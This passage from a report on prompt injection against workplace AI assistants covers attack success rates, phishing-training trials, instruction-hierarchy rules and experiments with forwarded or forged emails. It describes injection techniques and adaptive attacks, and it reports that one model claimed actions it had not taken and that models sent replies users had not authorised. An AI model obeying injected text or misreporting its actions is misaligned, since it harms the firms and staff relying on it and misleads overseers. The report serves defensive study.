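Injection nearly quadrupled the fraudster's success against GPT-5.4 and more than halved it against Opus 4.6. He and colleagues suggest that resisting persuasion and resisting injection are independent abilities. That fits GPT-5.4, which resisted persuasion well but injection poorly. It fits Opus 4.6 less well, because adding injection shouldn't make the fraud less successful if the abilities are independent. The crude injected command probably alerted Opus 4.6 to a fraud it would otherwise have missed.

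Losses fell with injection for nine of the 11 models, including some that the fraudster beat more often. The commands may have prompted a small early payment and then made the agent suspicious, though this is a guess.

Opus 4.6's results also make it look safer than it was. It often claimed to have done things it hadn't, and He and colleagues think that much of its apparent safety came from these claims. For instance, an agent might tell the fraudster that it had called the police when it hadn't contacted anyone.

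He and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 extra safety instructions. With these in place, the fraudster succeeded in 0.6% of tasks (one in 160) using persuasion alone, and in 45.0% when injection was added. A company that tested its agent only against persuasion would have thought the instructions had solved the problem.

### What the developers report

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the latest cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 had results for four kinds of use, some of them measured after repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had one score, for known attacks through connectors, which link an assistant to services such as email. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. The comparison predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

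In Anthropic's tests, the success rate of injections varied greatly with what the agent was doing. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February system card for Opus 4.6 reported that all 200 attempts against a coding agent failed. Against an agent that operates a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered that last rate to 57.1%. A company would therefore need the figure for the kind of agent it plans to use, rather than a single figure for the model.

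In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. These figures describe a model that is now two versions old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the November card, which again has a section on prompt injection.

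Comparing different developers' figures is risky even when they hire the same tester. Gray Swan also tested Beam, using an automated attacker that had learned its methods on Claude models. Reflection AI cites this as a reason for caution when comparing models. Such an attacker may do worse against an unfamiliar model even if that model is no safer.

### What a hundred attempts add

Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7, about 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, can be checked against a formula. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

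If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The attacker therefore has about a 9.5% chance of at least one success, well above the 5–6% that Anthropic reports.

Rounding could explain the whole difference. A single-attempt rate of "roughly 0.1%" could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which the formula converts to between 4.9% and 13.9% over a hundred attempts. A true single-attempt rate between 0.051% and 0.062% would give the reported 5–6%.

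The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 92 scenarios in 100 are impossible to break, and that attempts on the other eight succeed 1.25% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, averaged over all the scenarios, is only 5.7%, because most attempts are made on scenarios that can't be broken. Adaptive attackers should raise that chance, because they learn from each failure and their later attempts should be better than their first. Anthropic's two figures aren't precise enough to show how much each effect contributed.

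The screen-operating agent in the Opus 4.6 card is a clearer case. At a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would be enough to reach about 79%, but it took 200 to reach 78.6%. Rounding can't explain that gap, so some of the targets must have been far harder to break than others.

What counts as an attempt can also differ between studies. Hofer and colleagues report about 5% success against GPT-5, but 30% when they allowed four independent attempts. Four attempts with an average success rate of 5% can't produce more than 20% overall, whether or not they are independent, so the two figures must come from different ways of counting.

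More importantly for a company, an attacker who plans to email an invoice to the building firm can first practise on their own account with the same model, then send only the version that works. They couldn't watch the firm's assistant respond and try again a hundred times without attracting notice. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The company's filters and the clerk's exact question would probably lower that rate, but it would still be far above 0.1%, which is the success rate for an average attempt rather than a selected one. Selection may also partly explain why the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise worked 24 times out of 25.

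### Text in the employee's own message

In the competition, Reflection's tests and the work by Hofer and colleagues, the injected text reached the model through a tool, a file or a web page. The uses that VentureBeat lists from the system cards also involve content the agent comes across while working. In the fraud experiment, the text came from the attacker's own messages, so no employee carried it. The closest match at work would be an agent that deals directly with suppliers or customers.

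Other experiments more closely resemble an employee handing over a document. Lian and colleagues used uploaded files. Wanjura and colleagues put their instructions inside the papers being marked. A simple marking program would normally send the whole paper as part of the user's message, but they don't specify this in their summary. PromptArmor's leaderboard gives one figure per model, with no separate rate for user-supplied text. The rough comparison by Watson and colleagues, which used industrial paperwork, is still the closest to a direct test of the two routes.

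A defence that works for tool output could fail for pasted text. Reflection AI added a short policy to its agent's standing instructions that told it to ignore instructions in tool output and to treat the user's request as "the only trusted source of intent". The success rate of attacks on Beam fell from 3.1% to 0.3% in one test and from 3.6% to zero in the other, with little effect on its ordinary work. Reflection's tests don't cover the case where the clerk pastes the invoice, which puts the intruder's request in the user's message. The policy might even lead the agent to trust the request there.

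Researchers could easily test whether the way an injection reaches a model affects how often the model obeys it. They could give the same model the same invoice, containing the same injection, as a paste, an upload and a fetched email, and keep the clerk's question identical each time. Obedience is harder to score when the injection is in a ready-made prompt. Any obedience to an injection in a fetched email counts as a failure, but an employee who pastes in a prompt wants the model to follow most of it. Researchers would have to decide which steps the employee would have refused after reading them properly, and employees would disagree about some of those steps.

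## Trials of phishing training and what they imply for injected text

Most large companies already train staff to recognise phishing, often because a regulator requires it, and could easily add a lesson on prompt injection. There seems to be no published trial of such a lesson. But researchers have tested phishing training on tens of thousands of employees in their ordinary jobs, and in the trials with a control group it did little to reduce clicking.

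The usual method is called embedded training. A company sends its staff a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake.

### Trials with a control group

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the largest of these trials, which UC San Diego Health ran on 19,789 of its medical and office staff in 2023. The organisation divided them at random into five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw either a fixed page of advice or an interactive exercise, and this training was either general or tailored to the email they had just fallen for. Those who clicked in the fifth group saw only an error message.

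Across the ten emails, an average of 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, and the average for the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It almost disappeared for the most convincing email, a notice about holiday policy that fooled around 31% of people with or without training.

The staff also took a compulsory annual security course with material from the training company KnowBe4. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it.

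One reason for the weak effect is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who started one and gave up, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt this, because employees who completed the fixed page of advice did no better afterwards. However, employees had to answer every question to complete the exercise and only press a button to complete the page, so the two groups may differ.

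*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a worse result from an earlier trial, in which 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight fake emails over 15 months. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for an email, for example by entering a password. This half clicked 3,593 times (roughly 6.1% of emails), compared with 3,087 times (roughly 5.2%) for the other half.

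Lain and colleagues suggest the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative. Employees could also close the page without reading it, and the trial didn't test compulsory training.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later and smaller trial by Lain's team, found a small benefit from training. But Ho and colleagues point out that trained employees did no better than those who only received an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

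*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested training that staff took before any fake email arrived. The 12,511 participants worked for an American financial technology firm. About half watched videos and took a quiz, and nearly all the rest also practised on sample emails. Over the following months, each person received one fake phishing email. The click rates were 10.6% with videos alone, 10.4% with the added practice, and 9.8% with no training. There were no statistically significant differences between the groups in click rates or in how many people reported the email.

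The title makes a stronger claim than this result supports. Only 462 people went untrained, because the firm needed nearly everyone to take the course for compliance. With a control group that small, the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health.

In the newest study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed records of 19,341 university employees across 17 fake phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences in people and their jobs. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page made someone between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time.

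Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the records don't separate the effect of the page from the effect of having clicked, but they do allow a comparison between pages. The increase was about 6 points after a page with none of the design features the researchers looked for. It was close to zero after a page that discussed emotions or mental shortcuts and urged people to report suspicious emails. The university hadn't assigned the pages at random, but explaining how to report takes so little effort that it is worth trying anyway.

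### Studies with much better results

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, studied just over 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by one European group. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. This requirement addresses the main gap in the trial by Lain and colleagues. The share of fake emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of that year.

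This study had no untrained group, so the fall could have causes other than training. The January emails also differed from the December ones, and their success varied widely. One template fooled 36% of recipients, while others fooled nobody.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who fell for one email never fell for another, and they credit the training. The figure is weak evidence for that. Employees received about ten emails each, and 5.1% of emails succeeded. If every employee had a 5.1% chance of falling for each email, and training had no effect, about 78% of those who fell once would never have fallen again.

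One finding does fit with training having an effect. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the people fooled. But new employees also don't yet know what a normal company email looks like, and they might learn that from experience without any training.

Companies that sell training report even larger gains. According to ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working*, KnowBe4 calculates that about a third of employees are likely to fall for phishing before training and 19% after three months of it. This is another before-and-after comparison, and KnowBe4's annual course made no detectable difference at UC San Diego Health.

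A 2024 Leiden University meta-analysis of 69 studies helps explain the disagreement. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it found training clearly improves people's knowledge of security and their attitudes towards it, but changes their behaviour only minimally. A course that ends with a quiz can therefore look successful while providing little protection. Laboratory studies can also make training look more effective than it is, because volunteers may spend 15 minutes on material that an employee would close at once.

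| Study | Employees | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | Eight monthly emails in 2023 | Four kinds of training page against an error page, at random | Clicks 1.7 points lower with training |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | 15 months, 2019–2020 | Optional training page against none, at random | Clicks about 0.9 points higher with training |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | December 2024 to April 2025 | Videos, or videos and practice, against neither, at random | No significant change in clicks or reports |
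| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 | 2016–2020 | People who clicked against people who didn't, not at random | Next click 1.4 to 7.1 points likelier after a click and training page |
| Tóth and colleagues | Just over 1,300 | 12 months, 2024 | Start of the year against the end, with no control group | Successful emails fell from 8.5% to 4.2% |

### Why one email fools 2% and another 31%

At UC San Diego Health, the choice of email affected how many people were fooled far more than the training did. Only 1.9% of recipients fell for a notice about a login problem, while 30.8% fell for one about holiday policy. Rates varied even between emails on similar subjects, and only 7.6% fell for one about enrolling for benefits. If a company sent the holiday email in January and the login email in June, its click rate would fall sharply, and its managers might mistakenly credit the training.

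NIST has a scale for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect. It combines the number of visible warning signs, such as spelling mistakes or an odd web address, with how well the email's subject fits the recipient's normal work. Rozema and Davis found that 7.0% of people clicked on emails rated easy to detect, 8.7% on medium ones and 15.0% on hard ones.

A prompt from an apparent colleague could rate as hard on this scale, because it fits the job and may have no spelling mistakes, but that rating isn't enough to predict how many employees would run it. In the study by Tóth and colleagues, two of the fake emails looked like requests for help from inside the company. One asked for assistance and fooled 0.8% of recipients, while the other asked for a quick approval and fooled 10.6%. To learn how many of its staff would run an emailed prompt, a company would have to send them several different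 ones.

### Why reports matter more than clicks

An attacker often needs only one person to click. Suppose a phishing email goes to 200 employees and each has a 2% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is about 98%. If training lowers each person's chance by a tenth, to 1.8%, the chance of at least one click is still about 97%.

One employee who reports a phishing email can protect everyone else, because the security team can then delete the email from other inboxes and block the address it links to. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told they had caught a malicious email reported more often.

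The reports were also accurate enough to be useful. About 68% were of malicious or simulated phishing emails. Software handled most of the rest, so even with more than 21,000 employees, the IT department had only one or two emails a day to check by hand.

Reports of phishing often reach the security team after someone has already clicked. Rozema and Davis compared the time of the first report with that of the first click for each combination of fake email and training group. The report came first in between 36% and 55% of cases, depending on the training, and the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. An AI agent would make the delay more harmful, since it can send data out within moments of an employee running the prompt. A report would still protect colleagues who hadn't opened the email yet, unless the attacker had written to only one person.

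### What an employee could notice

Phishing training relies on employees noticing something wrong, having a chance to act on it, and finding out afterwards whether they were right. How far these conditions hold for injected text depends on how the text reaches the tool.

An emailed prompt, like the one in Anthropic's phishing exercise, is the closest to ordinary phishing, and training plausibly has a role in defending against it. The employee can see who sent the prompt and can read its instructions, including any that involve login keys or an outside address. Before running it, they can call the sender or forward the email to the security team. The company can also send harmless prompts of its own and tell people who run them what happened.

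Training might still have only a modest effect. If it reduced the ten runs in the earlier example of 500 emailed prompts by the same proportion as it reduced clicks at UC San Diego Health, nine would remain. A simple rule such as "never run a prompt you haven't read" might work better than general advice about phishing, but people would have to follow it even when a colleague seemed to be in a hurry.

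Employees can't notice hidden text in a document by reading it carefully. The clerk can examine the supplier's invoice as closely as any course recommends, and it will look normal. Nothing about uploading the file distinguishes it from any other upload, so the clerk has no cue to stop. The clerk also gets no feedback afterwards, because the total is correct whether or not the assistant has sent anything to a stranger. Judging by ICML's peer reviewers, telling people that such text exists is unlikely to be enough.

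Some injections are visible but buried in a long document. An employee could find these by reading every document in full before giving it to the tool. Suppose one outside document in 10,000 contains an injection and reading each document properly takes two minutes. Staff would spend about 330 hours reading for every injection they found, even if they never missed one.

Training can do even less when the tool fetches a document on its own, as in the finance director's search, because the employee never handles it. If the tool asks for approval before sending data out, the employee has a chance to refuse, though people soon get used to approving such requests.

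Software can sometimes add a warning sign that the message itself lacks. Lain and colleagues also tested a short warning above the fake emails, and it worked much better than training. Employees clicked on about 10.1% of emails without a warning and 3.6% of emails with one. A longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion did no better than the short one. The company put these warnings only on its fake emails, not on genuine emails that its filter rated as suspicious, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. The effect would probably be smaller in everyday use, with false alarms.

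An internal AI tool could show a similar warning when a document contains text addressed to a model, but only if the software recognised the injection, which Microsoft's filter failed to do with EchoLeak. If the software could do that reliably, it could also remove the text before the model read it, and the employee wouldn't need to decide anything.

### The dispute over awareness training

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man still recommends that organisations train staff to treat an AI tool's output as untrusted, and to be wary of prompts that ask a model to ignore its rules or disclose secrets. It also recommends human approval for risky actions and limits on what the tool can access, so it doesn't rely on training alone.

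Its warning signs are only partly useful. Current models have learned to resist crude demands to ignore their rules, and a more dangerous prompt may look like routine work. Advice to watch for requests for secrets is better, and would have applied to the prompt in Anthropic's exercise if the employee had read as far as the setup steps.

In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser argues against relying on advice to be careful with AI. He says it repeats the mistake of telling staff to be suspicious of links and attachments that they needed for their work. People come to trust an assistant that gives them good help every day, and nobody can stay sceptical of it all day. Zeltser cites a survey in which 66% of respondents relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

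He would keep some training but use it to teach employees when to escalate rather than what to fear. If a tool recommends something unusual or suggests bypassing a procedure, they should contact the security team instead of judging the tool themselves. He also wants payments and data exports to require confirmation steps that an agent can't skip, and he wants records of both what the tool suggested and what the employee did. Without those records, an investigator may blame the employee for a decision that the tool had shaped.

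Zeltser writes about AI tools that influence people's decisions, and prompt injection is only one way this can happen. His argument fits the phishing emails Barracuda found, which targeted the employee through the assistant's summary. It fits less well when an agent sends data out by itself, because the employee never sees a strange recommendation that they could escalate.

Even a company that sells awareness training concedes much of his case. In *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk*, an article for KnowBe4, Malik (2026) writes that in an indirect attack "the user sees nothing unusual". The practical defences he lists all concern system design and governance, such as limiting an agent's permissions and monitoring its actions. Yet Malik ends by calling for a culture of healthy scepticism around AI, like the one good organisations have built around email.

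The trials offer little evidence that training has built much of that scepticism around email. Zeltser and the Isle of Man centre both want a person to confirm high-risk actions, and both would test the tools with simulated attacks. They differ mainly over whether general warnings are worth an employee's time. The trials support Zeltser's view on that, although nobody has yet tested his alternative for AI tools either.

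### Do people notice a hijacked assistant?

A search in early December 2026 found no experiment on whether employees notice injected instructions in documents they give to an AI tool, or whether training helps them notice. The inference from phishing is therefore untested, although a few experiments have studied closely related questions.

Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, studied 21 people with programming and security experience who used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had tampered with so that it produced code with security flaws. Seven of eight participants missed the flaws with one kind of tampering, and ten of 13 missed them with another. Most participants said they had rarely or never considered the risk of such an attack.

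With so few participants, the true share of people who would miss the flaws could be anywhere from about 60% to just over 90%. The attack also assumed that the attacker already controlled the user's account or browser, unlike attacks that an employee unwittingly carries in. And flaws in code are hard to spot even when nobody has planted them. The result still suggests that expertise is weak protection once an attacker has compromised a tool the user trusts.

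*Are You Sure?* (2026) is larger, with 303 participants, and concerns people misled by AI agents. It compared three protections: a notice, a reminder that stays on the screen, and an alert that interrupts the work until the person acknowledges it. In a preliminary survey, people most often requested real-time warnings and periodic reminders. These requests show what people would accept, which may differ from what works.

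In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight online tasks alone and supervised an agent through eight others, on websites designed to manipulate visitors into particular choices. The researchers didn't tell them what the study was about. A study of injected text would need the same precaution, because employees who know they are looking for an injection will read far more carefully than a clerk with forty invoices to process.

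The Gray Swan competition offers different evidence, because attackers had to hide what the agent had done. In one attack that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, but the assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user that the five-star one is up. A scoring system, rather than a real user, judged whether replies looked suspicious. But a customer who received that reply would have to visit the product page to discover the problem.

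A company could run the missing trial on emailed prompts fairly easily by training a random half of its staff, sending everyone a harmless prompt from an apparent colleague, and counting how many people ran it and how many reported it. The difficulty is having enough staff. If 2% of untrained employees ran the prompt, the company would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved the rate. It would need more than 70,000 in each to detect a reduction of one-tenth, which is roughly the benefit at UC San Diego Health. Detecting an increase in reporting from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 in each group, which a large employer could manage.

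## Rules about whose instructions a model should follow

Employees often can't notice injected text, so rejecting it falls largely to the model. AI companies train their models to put the operator's rules above the user's request, and the user's request above tool output. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. For an internal AI tool, the operator is usually the employer.

The idea of ranking instructions by their source comes from OpenAI, where Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were easy to attack largely because they often gave an application's own rules the same priority as text from users and strangers. They generated training examples in which instructions of different rank conflicted, and the model learned to follow the higher-ranked instruction and answer as if it had never seen the other.

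Ranking whose instructions take priority only helps when instructions conflict. If a firm forbids its assistant to email payment records to new addresses, that rule applies even when the assistant mistakes a supplier's instruction to do so for a clerk's, because the firm outranks the clerk. Without such a rule, the supplier's instruction conflicts with nothing, and the assistant may treat it as an ordinary request from an employee.

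### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, puts a few root rules at the top, which nobody can override (OpenAI, 2025). Below them come OpenAI's other rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. Quoted text, file attachments and tool output have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user can give them authority, for example by asking an agent to follow the steps on a web page.

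The same version covers outside text that users paste into a message without marking where it begins or ends. The model should make its best guess at the boundaries and treat the passage as though the user had quoted it. If the passage contains an instruction that the user might not have noticed, or one that could have irreversible effects, the model should ask the user before following it, where possible.

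OpenAI gives an example similar to the clerk's invoice. A user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. A well-behaved assistant writes the summary, points out the odd line and asks whether the user meant it.

This is a fairly easy case, because the planted request is plainly harmful and has nothing to do with productivity tips. Instruction files are harder to judge. OpenAI writes that an AGENTS.md file checked into the current folder is probably more trustworthy than a stray text file in Downloads. The malicious file that Forever Security found was an AGENTS.md file in Downloads, so its name made it seem more trustworthy than its location did, and OpenAI's own coding agent usually followed it.

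OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with its predecessor and judged the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". He was judging the ranking as a whole, so the details on pasted text may still have changed. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

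OpenAI used to treat its principle on side effects, such as sending emails or deleting files, as a root rule. It is now a user-level rule, which users can explicitly override. This could matter for pasted text, because if a model treats a pasted passage as the user's own words, the passage could in principle override the rule. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. That may be right for text that users write themselves.

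The new version also includes an example in which an agent that normally pays invoices automatically should ask before paying one with changed bank details, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The agent doesn't have to work out who wrote the invoice, because the change itself is the reason to ask.

Anthropic's rules lead to much the same result. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. The sender of an email is not one of them. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, presumably including by pasting it, Claude should not follow those instructions directly but should take their presence into account when deciding what its principals would want.

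The two companies differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand most situations well enough to work out suitable rules itself. If an employee gives the model an invoice containing an odd request, both approaches rely on the model recognising that the request came from someone else.

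Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models actually behave. OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### One request in five forms

Suppose the invoice from the building firm's filter supplier asks the firm to send a list of this year's payments to a new email address. The request could be genuine, since suppliers do move their accounts departments and reconcile their books. It could also come from the intruder in the supplier's mailbox, who could use the payment amounts and dates to write a convincing fake invoice.

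In the first row of the table, the clerk has read the request and decided to grant it. In the other four, the clerk only wants the assistant to check the invoice total. The authority column follows OpenAI's October 2025 rules.

| How the request arrives | Its authority | What the assistant should do | What the assistant can tell about its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk types it | The clerk's | Send the list, unless the firm's rules forbid it | The clerk wrote the message, but the new address could have come from anywhere |
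| The clerk pastes the invoice without marks | None, if the assistant recognises outside text | Check the total, mention the request and ask before sending anything | Only what the layout and wording suggest |
| The clerk pastes the invoice as a quotation | None | Check the total and send nothing | Probably somebody other than the clerk wrote it |
| The clerk attaches the invoice as a file | None | Check the total and send nothing | The clerk supplied the file, but its author is uncertain |
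| The assistant fetches the email | None | Check the total and send nothing | The email came from the supplier's address |

When a clerk types a request that includes a new address taken from an invoice, there is no prompt injection. If an intruder wrote the invoice text, the intruder has deceived the clerk, and the assistant has done what an employee deliberately asked. Because the clerk retyped the address, the assistant can't see that it came from an invoice.

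The rules are hardest to apply when the clerk pastes outside text without marking it, particularly when the clerk types no question to set it apart. OpenAI mentions users who paste only an error message, hoping for an explanation. If the clerk pastes only the sentence asking for the list of payments, the model may receive the same characters as if the clerk had typed the request. The rules require opposite responses to pasted and typed requests, and nothing in the message shows which kind it is.

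In OpenAI's message format, the user role is used for what people type and also as "a catch-all" for other data the model needs, so even a correct user tag doesn't establish who wrote the text.

Quotation marks help, but an invoice may contain some of its own, which can make it unclear where a long quotation ends. OpenAI advises developers to put outside text in specially marked blocks or in a structured data format. Few clerks will do that by hand, but the tool's maker could do it for them, for instance by providing a separate box for pasted documents.

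An attachment has a clear boundary, but the assistant can't be sure who wrote it, since whoever made the file also chose its name and letterhead. The fetched email has the best provenance of the five because the mail system recorded the address it came from. In this example that record is accurate, but the request may still be fraudulent because the intruder is using the supplier's real mailbox.

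The answers change if the clerk asks the assistant to "deal with this invoice", because the clerk has then given the invoice's instructions some authority without saying how much. OpenAI's guidance is to follow instructions that are clearly intended and low-risk, ignore those that are clearly unrelated, and ask about any that the user might have intended but that could have serious side effects. Sending payment records to a new address belongs in the last group. But a model that asks about every small step would soon annoy users, and OpenAI warns that constant confirmations could teach them to approve everything.

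### When a colleague forwards the request

Companies often treat email from colleagues as safer than email from strangers, and an AI tool can apply the same rule. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and two universities, gives the example of an assistant whose policy marks outside senders as untrusted and internal senders as trusted. Under this policy, the same instruction gets a different label depending on who sent it.

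Chang and colleagues classify prompt injections along nine dimensions, including the source label. The other eight are whether the attack is split across several inputs, whether the user can see it, whether a person could understand it, whether it depends on a condition, whether it changes the agent's memory or settings, whether it fits the user's topic, whether it affects which tools the agent uses, and whether the agent still completes the original task. The researchers included a dimension only if it affects which defences work.

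They define "trusted" narrowly, as a label for how a system's policy treats a source. The label doesn't guarantee that the content is harmless or authorise every instruction in it. Under OpenAI's ranking too, a colleague's email that the assistant fetches is tool output and has no authority of its own. A company that marks internal email as trusted might reasonably skip the warning banner on it, but it would be a mistake to let the assistant follow instructions in that email on the strength of the label.

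Forwarding makes the label less reliable. Suppose the finance director receives the supplier's email and forwards it to the clerk with the note "please sort this out". Mail programs commonly copy the original into the new message as ordinary text. If the assistant labels the email by its sender, it will treat both the director's note and the supplier's text as internal, and so trust the supplier's text. The fake invoices that Sublime Security found in October contained instructions for agents to forward them within the company, which could have given them the same label.

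The assistant could treat everything below a forwarding header as outside text. That would help with honest mistakes, but the header is itself text in the email, which a sender can edit. If the director instead writes a new message explaining what the supplier wants, there is no header, and the supplier's request looks the same as one of the director's own.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that source labels can be wrong and that insiders can attack too. They also describe how a label can be lost over time, as when an assistant saves a rule from an untrusted document in memory and treats it as trusted guidance in a later session. Pasted text is another problem for their scheme. They exclude direct user instructions from it because these define the task against which they judge an injection, so an invoice pasted into the clerk's message arrives in the part of the input meant for the clerk's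 own instructions.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested models on 100 invented scenarios in which a colleague forwards an email from an outside contact. The colleague asks for an internal task that the assistant's user has authorised, such as creating a ticket, and for a reply to the outside contact, which the user has not approved. Nothing labels the contact as external, so the assistant has to work that out from the email addresses.

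Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. The scenarios involved no attacker or false claim. The models had permission for one request and seem to have applied it to the other because both were in the same thread. Since the colleague made both requests, the experiment shows how far models extend a colleague's authority, but not how often they obey the forwarded text.

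The results improved greatly when the user added one sentence saying that external communication needed their approval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then never wrote to the outsider, and GPT-5.2 did so in 12% of scenarios. With only 100 scenarios, a model with a true rate of 1% could easily score zero. A company could put a similar sentence in its tool's standing rules, and applying it doesn't depend on identifying who first made the request.

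### Emails that differ by one clause

Abdelnabi, who helped introduce the term indirect prompt injection, and Bagdasarian think the usual picture of instructions hidden in data is too simple. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is a factual claim rather than an instruction, so what matters is whether it is true. An assistant that disregards everything in outside emails will also disregard genuine approvals.

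Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory of privacy called contextual integrity in 2004. On this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is passed on. Patients expect a doctor to send their test results to a specialist, for instance, but not to their employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. On their account, many prompt injections give a false answer to one of these questions, such as a false claim about who is asking or what the user has agreed to.

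To test this, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which claimed in one version that a policy or earlier agreement had authorised the assistant to act, and made an ordinary request in the other. The researchers gave each email to an assistant that could send replies. In half the tests, the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In the other half, the user had given permission to reply.

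| Model | No permission, ordinary request | No permission, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% sent | 54.0% sent |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% sent | 88.2% sent |

When they had permission, both models replied more than 97% of the time, as they should have. SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, yet it sent far more unauthorised replies than the original. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have taught it to ignore text that looks like an attack, and these emails did not look like one.

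The false claim added only three or four percentage points to the failure rate. Most of the failures would have happened without it, because the models didn't keep to what the user had asked for. These models are also weaker than the ones a company would probably choose today. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to only about one in 150 of these emails.

The attack succeeded far more often when the attacker could adapt. The researchers had a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rewrite the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, and it eventually succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. It most often supplied false evidence that the user had already agreed. The assistant had recognised an original email as an injection, but it accepted the false evidence in the rewritten version as the user's own instruction.

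The researchers also tested whether two of Meta's injection classifiers could pick out the emails that claimed authority. Across all 8,400 emails, the classifiers did about as well as guessing. Better training could probably teach a classifier to recognise such claims, but it still couldn't tell from the email alone which claims were true, or whether the user had given permission to reply.

### Role confusion

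Rules that rank instructions by source also depend on the model correctly identifying the source of each piece of text. A model can misjudge even the fetched invoice, the clearest of the five cases under these rules, because of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

Under OpenAI's rule, the model has little except style and layout to go on when an employee pastes text without marking it. These clues help least when outside text reads as if an employee wrote it, as does much of the email between companies that work together every week.

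Role confusion and false claims are separate problems, although an attacker can exploit both in the same email. Even if a model always attributed the supplier's words to the supplier rather than the clerk, it would still have to assess the supplier's claim that the clerk had agreed to something on the phone.

### What is impossible and what is only difficult

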